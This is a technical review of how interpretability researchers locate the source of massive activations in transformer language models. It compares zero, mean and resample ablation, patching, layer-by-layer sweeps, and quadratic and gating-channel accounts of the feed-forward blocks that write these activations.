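To test whether a component is sufficient to produce a massive activation, the researcher patches its output from a run that has the activation into a run that lacks it, and checks whether the activation appears. Gemma-2-2B would be a convenient model for this, because it has massive activations with a BOS token and none without one.

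When two components work together, each can be necessary but not sufficient, or sufficient but not necessary. The table shows what happens if the step-up block needs a signal from both of two earlier blocks, and what happens if a signal from either one is enough.

| Trigger | Removing one block | Patching in one block |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals needed | Spike disappears | No spike |
| Either signal enough | Spike remains | Spike appears |

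If both signals are needed, only removal identifies the blocks, and if either is enough, only patching does. A researcher who runs only one test could therefore miss the trigger.

Patching the step-up block's own output is uninformative, because copying in an output that contains 2,600 puts 2,600 into the stream whatever the rest of the model does. Patching the block's input, or the output of an earlier block, is more useful because it tests whether the step-up block then produces the value by itself.

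### Zeroing massive activations or fixing them at their mean

Sun and colleagues (2024) show most clearly how much the replacement matters. They changed the hidden state once, at the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the model run normally. They set the massive activations either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on three collections of text (lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

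| Model | Intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

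Guessing would give about 40% accuracy on this mix of two-option and four-option tasks, so the zeroed models had lost all measurable ability. Setting the same activations to their means did essentially no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model relies on regardless of the text.

The control experiment zeroed the same number of activations of roughly median size, which didn't reduce performance. This rules out that the model breaks whenever a few activations are zeroed. But the control made much smaller changes than zeroing the massive activations did. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing a median activation changes it by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest changes it by about 2,557. The control therefore can't show whether the model is sensitive to these particular channels or to any change of that size. Setting the massive activations to their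 means is better evidence on this point, since it typically changed the largest one by 141 without harming performance.

Neither intervention provides evidence about the source, because both act on the value after a block has written it. The results would have been the same whichever block had written it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead removed the output of the FFN that writes the value.

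A more forceful version changes the spike channels throughout the network. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed three channels at zero or at their median before and after every layer, so no later layer could restore their values. In Llama-3-8B, the average share of attention going to the BOS token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the attention sinks survived, with shares of 55.0% and 71.3%, slightly above their normal levels. The prediction loss still rose by at least 4.5 in all three models, compared with at most 0.18 when Li fixed random channels instead. Li used only eight texts, and the random channels again matched the spike channels in number but not in the size of their values.

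In GPT-2, zeroing key weights weakened the attention sink, although fixing the spike channels did not. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) zeroed the three columns of the key matrices that read the spike channels, and attention to the first token fell to 65.2% of its normal level. Zeroing three random columns had no effect. Normalisation may explain why only the change to the weights weakened the sink. Removing the spikes from the stream makes the other channels larger after normalisation, and these could be enough to maintain the sink, whereas zeroing the key weights leaves the normalised input unchanged. Other differences between the two experiments might also be responsible, but this is a good reason to treat removing the massive activation and preventing a block from reading it as separate interventions.

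### Masking channels in Qwen3-4B

Shi and colleagues took a different approach. They wanted to weaken the influence of massive activations without destroying the model, and developed a method called WeMask. It uses the learned factors $w_c$ in the RMSNorm before each attention block. For the token with the massive activation, it zeroes the attention input in the $k$ channels with the largest factors:

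$$\tilde{h}_c = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |w_c| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ h_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared this with masking randomly chosen channels and with masking the channels with the largest magnitudes. The model was Qwen3-4B after instruction fine-tuning, and the scores are percentages on three question-answering benchmarks.

| Mask | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
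|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 86.69 | 65.15 |
| Random channels | 56.02 | 57.52 | 53.67 |
| Largest magnitudes | 49.24 | 29.10 | 51.14 |
| WeMask | 81.03 | 87.54 | 64.63 |

Masking the largest magnitudes reduced the model's accuracy to roughly chance, which is 50% on PIQA and StrategyQA and about 25% on ARC-Challenge. On PIQA and ARC-Challenge, it lowered accuracy as much as masking the token's entire attention input, which gave 49.44% and 29.66%. These results agree with the zeroing results in the LLaMA2 models.

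Shi and colleagues argue that WeMask suppresses harmful dominance while preserving useful information. A simpler explanation is that it leaves the spike channels alone. Even with 70% of the channels masked, the model scored 81.01 on PIQA and 86.25 on ARC-Challenge. If the masked channels had included the spike channels, the results should have resembled those for the largest-magnitude mask. The spike channels therefore probably have small RMSNorm factors. The random mask would include the spike channels some of the time, which fits its intermediate scores.

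The claim that WeMask consistently improves performance is also doubtful. On StrategyQA, WeMask scores lower in this comparison than no mask, which scores 65.15. The paper's main results give the unmasked score as 64.15, and WeMask beats only that lower figure. For each benchmark, Shi and colleagues used the proportion of masked channels at which WeMask scored best, so its gains of less than one point on the other two benchmarks are weak evidence. Like the LLaMA2 interventions, the comparison concerns the effects of massive activations, not their origin, because the mask acts on what attention reads, several steps after the FFN has written the value.

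### How ablation choices change results elsewhere

Miller and colleagues studied the same problem for circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out a particular task. They reviewed seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method. They retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Researchers usually score this circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring what percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains.

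The score rose from the original 87% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, and the median was well over 100% when they also limited the ablation to the token positions specified by the circuit. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position lowered them further. Some scores were below zero, which means that the supposed circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first.

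Another of their tests is closer to massive activations. It used a tiny transformer compiled directly from a program, so its correct circuit was known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every text. This connection counts as necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which replaces the positions with identical ones. A massive activation on a BOS token is also constant across texts, so resampling would miss it too.

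Later work suggests that the choice of replacement matters less when researchers remove a few components than when they keep a few and replace the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when components were removed. When only a circuit was kept and the rest of the model was replaced, predictions survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation but only 3% with resample ablation. The paper attributes the higher figure to zero ablation also deleting components outside the circuit that oppose the prediction.

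*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama models. With zero ablation, one comparison set of attention heads in a 3B model scored highly when kept alone, but removing it did much less harm than removing the circuit under study.

Several ablation studies reached the same conclusions with different replacements. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples to give sums that are off by one. When the heads responsible were removed, it returned to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each input. Li and Subramani also found that their conclusions held when they switched from zero to mean ablation. But the choice of replacement sometimes matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads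 one at a time scored 0.603 with zero and 0.753 with the mean, whereas a method that accounts for joint ablation scored at least 0.941 with every replacement.

A search for the source of a massive activation usually removes one component at a time, but the choice of replacement can still matter a great deal. In LLaMA2, Sun and colleagues changed at most four numbers, and the choice between zero and the mean determined whether the model worked at all. Zero and mean ablation probably agree in other studies because the components' outputs vary with the text, so both replacements remove the relevant information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that mean ablation can push a model outside its normal range and affect performance unpredictably, but prefers it to activation patching because it finds more complete circuits. Mean ablation is too conservative for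 a constant value because it leaves that value unchanged.

### A default for locating the source

The best way to start locating a source is to replace one block's output with zeros, on the spike token only, and run all later blocks on the changed hidden state. The researcher repeats this for every block up to and including the step-up block, each time recording the signed value in the spike channel, the largest magnitude in the hidden state, and what each later block adds.

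Blocks are the right target because they are few and ablating them changes the process that produces the value. Ablating only at the spike token disturbs the rest of the text as little as possible. Zero is the right first replacement because, unlike the mean or a resampled value, it can't contain the massive activation or a constant signal that triggers it. Letting later blocks respond can reveal triggers and backups, and the recorded outputs show the direct effects in the same run.

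Zeroing can still give a false positive. In the first layers, the residual stream contains little besides the token's starting vector and a few block outputs, so removing one output can greatly change the next block's normalised input. The spike could then disappear because that input is abnormal, even if the removed block supplied no specific signal. A second run should therefore replace the block's output with its average over non-spike tokens, which also contains no massive activation but is typical in size for the block.

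If the spike disappears whether the block's output is replaced with zero or with the ordinary-token average, the block is very likely necessary. If it disappears only with zero, the cause may be the unusual input. If it disappears only with the average, the average may contain something that suppresses the spike, which would be spoofing. For a single channel or neuron, a sweep like that of Mao and colleagues is safer than either replacement because it shows the value at which the spike disappears. Patching the component into a run without the spike then tests whether its signal is enough to produce one.

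## Removing layers, feed-forward networks and normalisation one at a time

A sweep applies the same ablation to each block of the network in turn, so a researcher can compare the blocks under identical conditions. Two published experiments each cover part of such a sweep. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed FFN outputs from chosen layers of three models, and Shi and colleagues removed two components of a single layer in a fourth. The massive activation never appeared in LLaMA3 8B, but a large value came back in Qwen3-4B.

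### The sweep as a procedure

The procedure below assumes that a trace of the intact model has already identified the spike token $t$ and the spike channel $c$.

```
run the intact model on the text
save every hidden state and every block output

for each layer l = 1, 2, ..., L:
    for each target in [attention output, FFN output, both]:
        for each replacement r in [zeros, ordinary-token average]:
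            rerun the model on the same text,
                setting the target to r at token t only
            for each layer m = l, ..., L:
                record the signed value at token t, channel c
                record the largest magnitude at token t
                record the largest magnitude at any token
                record what each block of layer m added to channel c
```

Blocks before the ablated one run on unchanged input, so their outputs should match the intact run exactly. If they don't, the code is altering something it shouldn't. Another quick check is to replace a block's output with its own saved value, which should change nothing.

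The sweep takes little compute when the spike token comes first, because its hidden states can then be followed with a one-token input. For Qwen3 8B, testing three targets in each of 36 layers with two replacements takes 216 single-token passes. Measuring attention sinks and checking whether the spike has moved to another token both require a longer text.

Removing a component can move a spike to a different token. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) traces the largest tokens in a vision transformer, a model that processes patches of an image as tokens, to the FFNs of two neighbouring layers. Removing attention from those layers and the two before them made some tokens massive that normally are not, so attention helped determine which tokens the FFNs made large. A sweep that measured only the original spike token would miss this.

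*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used a similar sweep to find where a model assembles a word that its tokeniser has split into pieces. It zeroed FFN outputs one layer at a time at a single token position. Removing the layer 2 FFN lowered the score for successful assembly from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 1 FFN lowered it by a comparable amount. Removing an FFN beyond layer 4 left the score above 0.93. The attention block in layer 2 contributed only a small signal, which that layer's FFN used to build the result.

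A block can look important or unimportant depending on which tokens the ablation covers. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) zeroed the FFNs of three middle layers in Gemma-4 and measured the model's loss on 80 answers about images. The loss rose by 0.044 when the ablation covered only image tokens, and by 0.678 when it covered only text tokens. The effects of removing FFNs one at a time also don't always predict the effect of removing them together. At the image tokens, the single removals changed the loss by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002, which add up to a decrease of 0.057, but removing all three together raised it by 0.044.

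### A toy model with four blocks

Consider a model with two layers and a spike channel that starts at zero.

- Block 1 (attention) adds 0.3 to the spike channel and also writes a trigger into another channel.
- Block 2 (FFN) adds 600 to the spike channel if the trigger is present, and nothing otherwise.
- Block 3 (attention) always adds 0.2.
- Block 4 (FFN) subtracts 590 if the spike channel is far larger than all the others, and nothing otherwise.

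The table shows the running total in the spike channel after each block. In the last row, the output of block 2 is halved instead of removed.

| Removed | Normally adds | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.3 | 600.3 | 600.5 | 10.5 |
| Block 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Block 2 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 (blocks 1 and 2) | 600.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
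| Block 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 600.3 | 600.3 | 10.3 |
| Block 4 | −590 | 0.3 | 600.3 | 600.5 | 600.5 |
| Half of block 2 | 600 | 0.3 | 300.3 | 300.5 | −289.5 |

The most informative column is the one after block 2, where the spike first appears. Removing either block 1 or block 2 eliminates the spike there, but the second column shows that they contribute differently. Block 2 normally adds about as much as removing it takes away, while block 1 adds only 0.3, so almost all of block 1's effect is indirect.

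Removing all of layer 1 gives the same totals as removing block 1. Layer-level ablation is a reasonable first step in a deep model, but it can't show which of the two blocks wrote the value.

The final column is misleading on its own. The intact model ends at 10.5, with no massive activation, while the model without block 4 ends at 600.5. Someone recording only the last hidden state might conclude that block 4 suppresses a massive activation and that block 2 hardly matters, since removing it changes the final value by 10. Recording every later layer avoids this error.

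In the last row, block 4 subtracts 590 from a spike of 300 and leaves −289.5. It overshoots because its input is normalised, which preserves the spike channel's dominance but not the spike's size. Late blocks in real models may behave similarly. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of spike tokens differ before the step-up block but point in almost the same direction after it, and normalisation then removes most of the difference in their size. An ablation that only weakens a massive activation could therefore produce a large value of the opposite sign near the end of the network.

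### Removing one feed-forward output in LLaMA3 8B

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the FFN's contribution to the BOS token and left the rest of the layer in place. With $x^{(l)}$ for the token's vector as it enters layer $l$, the changed update is

$$x_{\text{BOS}}^{(l+1)} \leftarrow x_{\text{BOS}}^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

The normal update adds the FFN's output to the layer's input and attention output. In LLaMA3 8B, the FFN's output was removed in layer 1, where the massive activation emerges, and every later block ran on the changed vector.

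| Outcome | Intact model | FFN output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the BOS token, relative to other tokens | About 100 times | Within a factor of 2 |
| Share of heads with a sink on the BOS token | 85–100% | 0% |
| Entropy of the token vectors | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |

The first row is the most relevant to the source. The paper's text gives the normal ratio as about a hundred and a figure caption gives it as about a thousand, but the ablation removes the gap either way. Although the experiment measures a norm, the result also rules out a massive activation by the usual criterion of a thousand times the typical value. LLaMA3 8B has 4,096 channels, so a token of norm $N$ has a typical channel value of about $N/64$. No value in a BOS vector of norm $2N$ can exceed $2N$, which is only 128 times that typical value.

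Removing the FFN's output leaves the attention output in place, so any signal in it still reaches the later blocks, and normalisation no longer shrinks that signal. Yet the BOS norm stayed ordinary, so apparently no later block in LLaMA3 8B rebuilds the spike by itself.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink if the attention that the BOS token receives, averaged over all tokens, is at least 0.3. A sink rate of zero therefore means that every head fell below 0.3, but some heads could still have given the BOS token a quarter of their attention.

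Entropy here measures how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions. If $X$ is the matrix of all token vectors and $\sigma_j$ its singular values, which give the size of the matrix along perpendicular directions, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is near zero when almost everything lies along one direction, a state the paper calls compression. The paper also proves that a massive activation forces this state. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the BOS vector and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens. The simplest form of the bound is

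$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

Suppose there are 100 other tokens, each of norm 1. If the BOS token has norm 100, then $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 100, so a single direction holds at least 99% of the total. If the BOS token has norm 2, the guaranteed share is under 4%. The rise in entropy after the ablation is therefore largely a mathematical consequence of the smaller norm and adds little independent evidence about the source.

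A second experiment, in Pythia 410M, comes closer to isolating the spike than deleting the FFN's whole output does. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues limited the largest value in the BOS vector to a range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$ and varied $\gamma$. As the norm fell, entropy rose and attention sinks generally weakened, although the sinks responded less predictably. (The caption gives the opposite result for entropy, but the text agrees with the bound.) The researchers also mention models in which sinks persist after compression has gone. The FFN's link to the massive activation is therefore better supported than the massive activation's link to the sinks.

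### Why the layer may depend on the first token

The result in layer 1 probably holds only when the text begins with a BOS token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured attention sinks with and without the BOS token in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of LLaMA3 8B. For each layer, they report the share of heads with a sink on the first token, averaged over that layer and all later ones. Subtracting successive totals gives the share in each layer.

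With the BOS token, about 99% of the heads in layer 2 have a sink on it. Without the token, almost no heads in layer 2 have a sink, but nearly all in layer 3 do. Sinks usually become widespread one layer after the massive activation appears, so the source is probably the FFN of layer 1 when there is a BOS token and the FFN of layer 2 when there isn't. The same calculation gives the same pattern for LLaMA-3.2-1B. This is consistent with the result of Mao and colleagues, who used no BOS token in that model and placed the source in layer 2.

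This is inferred from attention rather than measured from the spike itself, and it doesn't account for the finding by Shi and colleagues that the spike emerges in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B, which agrees with neither case. A sweep should cover inputs with and without a BOS token, because ablating layer 1 on a text without one might remove something other than the component that writes the spike.

### Models that build the spike in stages

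In some models, several FFNs are involved. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated the FFNs of layers 4 and 5 in Qwen2 7B, and those of layers 1 and 6–8 in Pythia 410M. Removing any one stage only partly reduced compression, while removing all of them eliminated it. They infer that the stages' effects add up. A separate ablation in Pythia 410M also suggested that the FFNs make the massive activation appear.

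The inference is reasonable, because if the first stage merely triggered the second, removing the first should have eliminated both and had the full effect. Sun and colleagues (2026) also traced the related Qwen2.5 7B and found step-up FFNs in the same two layers, which supports the inference.

A partial change in entropy doesn't measure how much each stage contributes to the spike. In the example with 100 ordinary tokens, halving the BOS norm from 100 to 50 lowers the guaranteed share of the main direction only from 99% to 96%, so a stage could supply half of the massive activation and still have little effect on compression. Recording the signed value in the spike channel after each removal would give the contributions directly. It would also show whether the second stage writes more than usual when the first is missing, in which case the contributions wouldn't simply add.

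A sweep can also fail to find a responsible block. In Gemma 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that token norms are already very high at the start, which they attribute to the lookup table. The early layers then shrink the norms of the other tokens and leave the BOS token's norm large. Removing a block's output at the BOS token wouldn't locate the cause, because the gap comes from the blocks' effect on the other tokens. In a model like this, the sweep needs two extra conditions, one that replaces the starting vector and one that ablates blocks at the other tokens.

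### Removing the FFN from the emergence layer of Qwen3-4B

To separate the roles of the FFN and the RMSNorm that precedes it, Shi and colleagues removed each in turn from the emergence layer of Qwen3-4B (layer 7) and plotted the hidden states at every depth.

Without the FFN, the first token still developed large values in the middle layers, but they faded in later layers. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation persisted through the network but was much smaller. Shi and colleagues conclude that the FFN is the dominant component because it generates and sustains the massive activation, while the RMSNorm regulates its scale. They suggest that large values still appeared without the FFN because earlier parts of the network can briefly produce elevated activations.

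That explanation can't be right as stated. Removing an FFN doesn't change the input to the blocks before it, so their output is the same as in the intact model. Shi and colleagues report that in the intact model, the first token is no larger than the others before layer 7. Whatever became large after the ablation must therefore have come from blocks after the removed FFN.

The claim that the FFN sustains the massive activation has a similar problem, because the residual stream carries a value forward on its own. If the values did vanish, some later blocks must have subtracted them. The fade was also gradual, whereas the intact Qwen3 8B cancels the massive activation in its last two layers. So the blocks that subtracted the values may not be the ones that normally do so.

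### Two explanations for the returning value

Qwen3-4B may have another writer after layer 7. If so, it is probably inactive in the intact model, because the traces of Qwen3-4B and its larger relatives show a single jump. The massive activation itself could suppress the second writer through normalisation, and removing the FFN would lift that suppression.

Alternatively, the ablation may have given the later blocks an input they never normally receive, with the ordinary channels at many times their usual size. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives the same warning about its own zero ablations of attention heads, which create inputs outside the range that later layers normally receive. The FFN's roughly quadratic response makes the problem worse, because an FFN that normally plays no part in massive activations could write a large value in response to the oversized input.

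Sun and colleagues (2026) report that a model's spike channels rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. A true second writer should therefore reproduce at least roughly the same channels, signs and ratios, while an accidental response need not. Replacing the FFN's output with its average over ordinary tokens would also help distinguish the two explanations. If the large value still appeared, the absence of FFN output would be a less likely cause, although the later blocks would still receive an unusual first token.

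The returning value also may not have been massive. Shi and colleagues describe the result in words and a plot but give no sizes. If the intact value were 10,000, a return to 5,000 would mean that the model can largely replace the missing FFN, while a return to 50 would be a modest disturbance that doesn't meet the usual criterion. Without the sizes, readers can't tell which happened. The channels and signs are missing too, so readers also can't tell whether the same activation returned.

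The experiment supports a narrower claim than Shi and colleagues make, which is that the FFN of layer 7 is necessary for the massive activation that normally lasts through the deep layers. The best evidence that this FFN is the source is their trace of the intact model, which shows it writing the value. The ablation alone counts slightly against a single source, because something large appeared without that FFN. The contrast with LLaMA3 8B, where nothing comparable appeared, may reflect a real difference between the models. It could also come from differences in ablation depth or first token, or from one study reporting norms while the other describes a plot.

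### What removing the normalisation tests

Removing the FFN deletes the component that produces the massive activation, whereas removing the RMSNorm leaves the FFN running on a different input. Comparing the two removals therefore doesn't rank the FFN and the RMSNorm as sources of the activation.

A smaller spike is what one would expect from almost any FFN of this type if its input shrinks. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, the SiLU function in the step-up block leaves its inputs almost unchanged. The output is then close to a product of two linear functions of the input, so multiplying the input by a factor $g$ multiplies the output by about $g^2$:

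$$\mathrm{FFN}(g\,h) \approx g^2\, \mathrm{FFN}(h)$$

If Qwen3-4B behaves similarly, the spike should shrink to about a ninth of its size if the unnormalised vector is a third as large as the normalised one, and quadruple if it is twice as large. The reduction that Shi and colleagues observed might therefore reflect only the size of the first token's vector when it reaches layer 7, rather than any special role of the RMSNorm in that layer.

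They also have other evidence that this RMSNorm matters. Dividing by the root mean square gives every token the same norm, so any difference in size between tokens after the RMSNorm must come from the learned factors. In layer 7, the first token is much larger than the others after the RMSNorm, which doesn't happen in earlier layers. More of its squared size also lies in the channels with the largest factors than for other tokens. The learned factors clearly favour the first token here, but these measurements on the intact model don't show how much of the massive activation depends on that advantage.

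Removing the whole RMSNorm drops both the division and the learned factors, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner design would keep the division and set all the factors to one. The first token would then reach the FFN at the same norm as every other token, without the extra weight on particular channels. If the massive activation collapsed, the learned factors would be essential to it. A second run could keep the factors but scale the result to a range of sizes, which would show how the massive activation depends on the size of the FFN's input.

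The persistence of the smaller spike is also ambiguous. In the toy model, halving the spike left a large negative value after the last block, because that block still subtracted its usual amount. If the late blocks of Qwen3-4B also subtract the same amount whatever the spike's size, part of what remained near the end could be a similar overshoot. In a plot of magnitudes, this would look like a surviving massive activation, but the signed value in the spike channel would show the change of sign.

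## Narrowing the source to neurons, channels and single weights

The step-up FFN of LLaMA2-7B contains about 135 million weights, so finding the block still leaves much to search. Some researchers have used the weights to work out which inputs make the block produce an extreme output. Others have removed small parts of the block, in one case a single weight, and measured how well the model still works.

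Both approaches start from the same sum. For a token with normalised input $h$, the FFN adds to channel $k$

$$y_k = \sum_n d_{kn}\, g_n, \qquad g_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(u_n \cdot h)\,(v_n \cdot h)$$

Here $u_n$ and $v_n$ are neuron $n$'s rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $d_{kn}$ is the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects the neuron to channel $k$. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) recorded these quantities for the BOS token in Llama-3-8B. They found that extreme values appear first in the neuron activations $g_n$ of layer 2, before $W_{\text{down}}$ mixes them into the channels of the residual stream.

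### The FFN as a quadratic amplifier

Sun and colleagues (2026) simplify the sum by leaving out SiLU, which left the gate values of spike tokens almost unchanged in the 1,024 sentences they ran through LLaMA2-7B. If SiLU acts as an identity, each output channel is a quadratic form:

$$y_k \approx \sum_n d_{kn}(u_n \cdot h)(v_n \cdot h) = h^\top S_k h, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n d_{kn}\,(u_n v_n^\top + v_n u_n^\top)$$

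The matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and the output becomes

$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot h)^2$$

In the spike channels of LLaMA2-7B, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, while ordinary channels have no such outlier. Keeping only the largest term gives $y_k \approx \lambda (s \cdot h)^2$, where $s$ is the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues absorb the learned factors of RMSNorm into the weight matrices, so $h$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, then $s \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

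$$y_k \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The preprint gives this last step as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, without the square, which looks like a misprint because the line before it has the square. With 4,096 channels and a cosine of 0.5, the correct output is $1{,}024\lambda$, but the printed formula gives $32\lambda$. Because of the square, halving the cosine cuts the output to a quarter, and the sign of the spike depends only on $\lambda$. This fits the observation that each massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has the same sign from text to text.

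A single neuron is enough to produce this pattern. If neuron $n$ supplies nearly everything in channel $k$, then $S_k$ has only two nonzero eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \frac{d_{kn}}{2}\big(u_n \cdot v_n \pm \|u_n\|\,\|v_n\|\big)$$

If $u_n$ and $v_n$ point in the same direction, $\lambda_-$ is zero. Even at a cosine of 0.9, $\lambda_+$ is 19 times as large as $\lambda_-$. Sun and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in the weights. For spike channels, $W_{\text{down}}$ has unusually large entries for certain neurons, whose gate and up rows are nearly parallel. The trigger direction is then the direction of the neuron's input weights, so it is the same for every channel the neuron writes to. This would explain why a model's spike channels rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios.

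They also measured the overall size of the quadratic form for every channel and every FFN in LLaMA2-7B. It was exceptionally large only for the spike channels in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, it was largest for channels 788, 1384 and 4062, which also carry the massive activations.

This evidence comes from weights and recorded activations. An ablation could test the account more directly by removing the component of $h$ along $s$, for the spike token only, and checking whether the spike disappears.

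*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) also traces tokens with very large norms to an input direction. It approximates each module by a single matrix and finds that this direction is the matrix's leading right singular vector, the input direction the matrix stretches most. Varying the size of the input would help distinguish this linear approximation from the quadratic one, because doubling the input should double the output under the linear approximation and quadruple it under the quadratic one.

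### One input channel as a gate

Mao and colleagues propose that the trigger is a single channel of the FFN's input, which they call the massive activation gating channel. Their argument splits the input into the value $x$ of a chosen channel $c$ and everything else. As $x$ grows, the rest of the input matters less and less. Each neuron's gate value approaches $x\,u_{nc}$ and its up value approaches $x\,v_{nc}$, where $u_{nc}$ and $v_{nc}$ are the neuron's weights on channel $c$. SiLU passes the gate value if $u_{nc}$ is positive and pushes it to zero if $u_{nc}$ is negative. The whole output vector is therefore

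$$y(x) = x^2 \sum_{n:\,u_{nc}>0} u_{nc}\, v_{nc}\, d_n + o(x^2)$$

where $d_n$ is neuron $n$'s column of $W_{\text{down}}$ and $o(x^2)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible next to $x^2$. If $x$ becomes very negative instead, the neurons with negative $u_{nc}$ are the ones that count.

The theorem holds for any channel of any gated FFN of this type, but massive activations arise only if the sum is concentrated in a few columns that have a few outsized entries. Mao and colleagues checked all 2,048 input channels of the step-up FFN in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Channel 894 had the highest concentration, with neuron 1417 alone accounting for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in the sum. That neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ has the same few large entries as the massive activation.

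The theorem describes a limit and doesn't show that the first token's normal value of about 8.8 is large enough to be near it. Mao and colleagues report that the limiting output and column 1417 are almost parallel (the sine of the angle is 0.0055), but they computed both vectors from the weights. Their comparison with real activations is looser, since they kept a column only if its cosine similarity with the measured output exceeded 0.9 in magnitude. The kept columns do resemble the output, but they were selected for that resemblance.

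The table gives their results for six models. The last two columns show their test of whether SiLU acts as an identity, which compares the vector of gate values before and after SiLU. Both numbers should be close to 1 if it does. Channel and neuron numbers start from 0, as in the software.

| Model | Gating channel | Direction | Main neurons | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
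| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

To find the gating channel, Mao and colleagues took the channel whose average input differed most between the first and second tokens. In QwQ-32B, several of the largest differences were in channels that already carried massive activations, so they chose the channel with the largest difference outside that group. If the channels with massive activations already stood out in this FFN's input, an earlier block had probably begun writing to them.

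### Does the failed SiLU test rule out the quadratic account?

Mao and colleagues conclude that the identity assumption approximately holds only in LLaMA-2-7B, the model for which Sun and colleagues (2026) presented their evidence. There is no fixed cut-off for when the assumption holds, and DeepSeek-R1-8B comes fairly close. In the two Qwen-based models, however, the assumption clearly fails as a description of the whole gate vector.

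However, the test counts thousands of neurons that may not contribute to the spike. Suppose one neuron in LLaMA-3.2-1B writes the massive activation and has a gate value of 20, while each of the other 8,191 has a gate value of −3. SiLU leaves the 20 unchanged and shrinks each −3 to about −0.14. The cosine similarity would be 0.60 and the length ratio 0.09, even though SiLU acts as an identity for the neuron that writes the massive activation. A better test would weight each neuron by its contribution to the spike channel.

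The theorem also gives quadratic growth without assuming that SiLU is an identity, only that it passes large positive values and blocks large negative ones. Restricting the quadratic form to neurons whose gates are open could therefore largely reconcile the two accounts. It would also correct a flaw in the original formula, which gives the same spike for an input pointing exactly away from the trigger direction as for one pointing towards it. With SiLU, the reversed input closes the gate. The accounts still differ on whether the trigger is essentially one channel or a direction spread across many.

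### What the random inputs and the sweep show

In the earlier random-input experiment, Mao and colleagues drew the inputs to the FFN of LLaMA-3.2-1B from a Pareto distribution, which produces occasional very large values. When the largest value was in channel 894, using a distribution with larger extremes raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. They compared channel 894 only with channels 0 and 1742, but their calculation for all 2,048 channels makes it less likely that they missed a channel with a larger effect.

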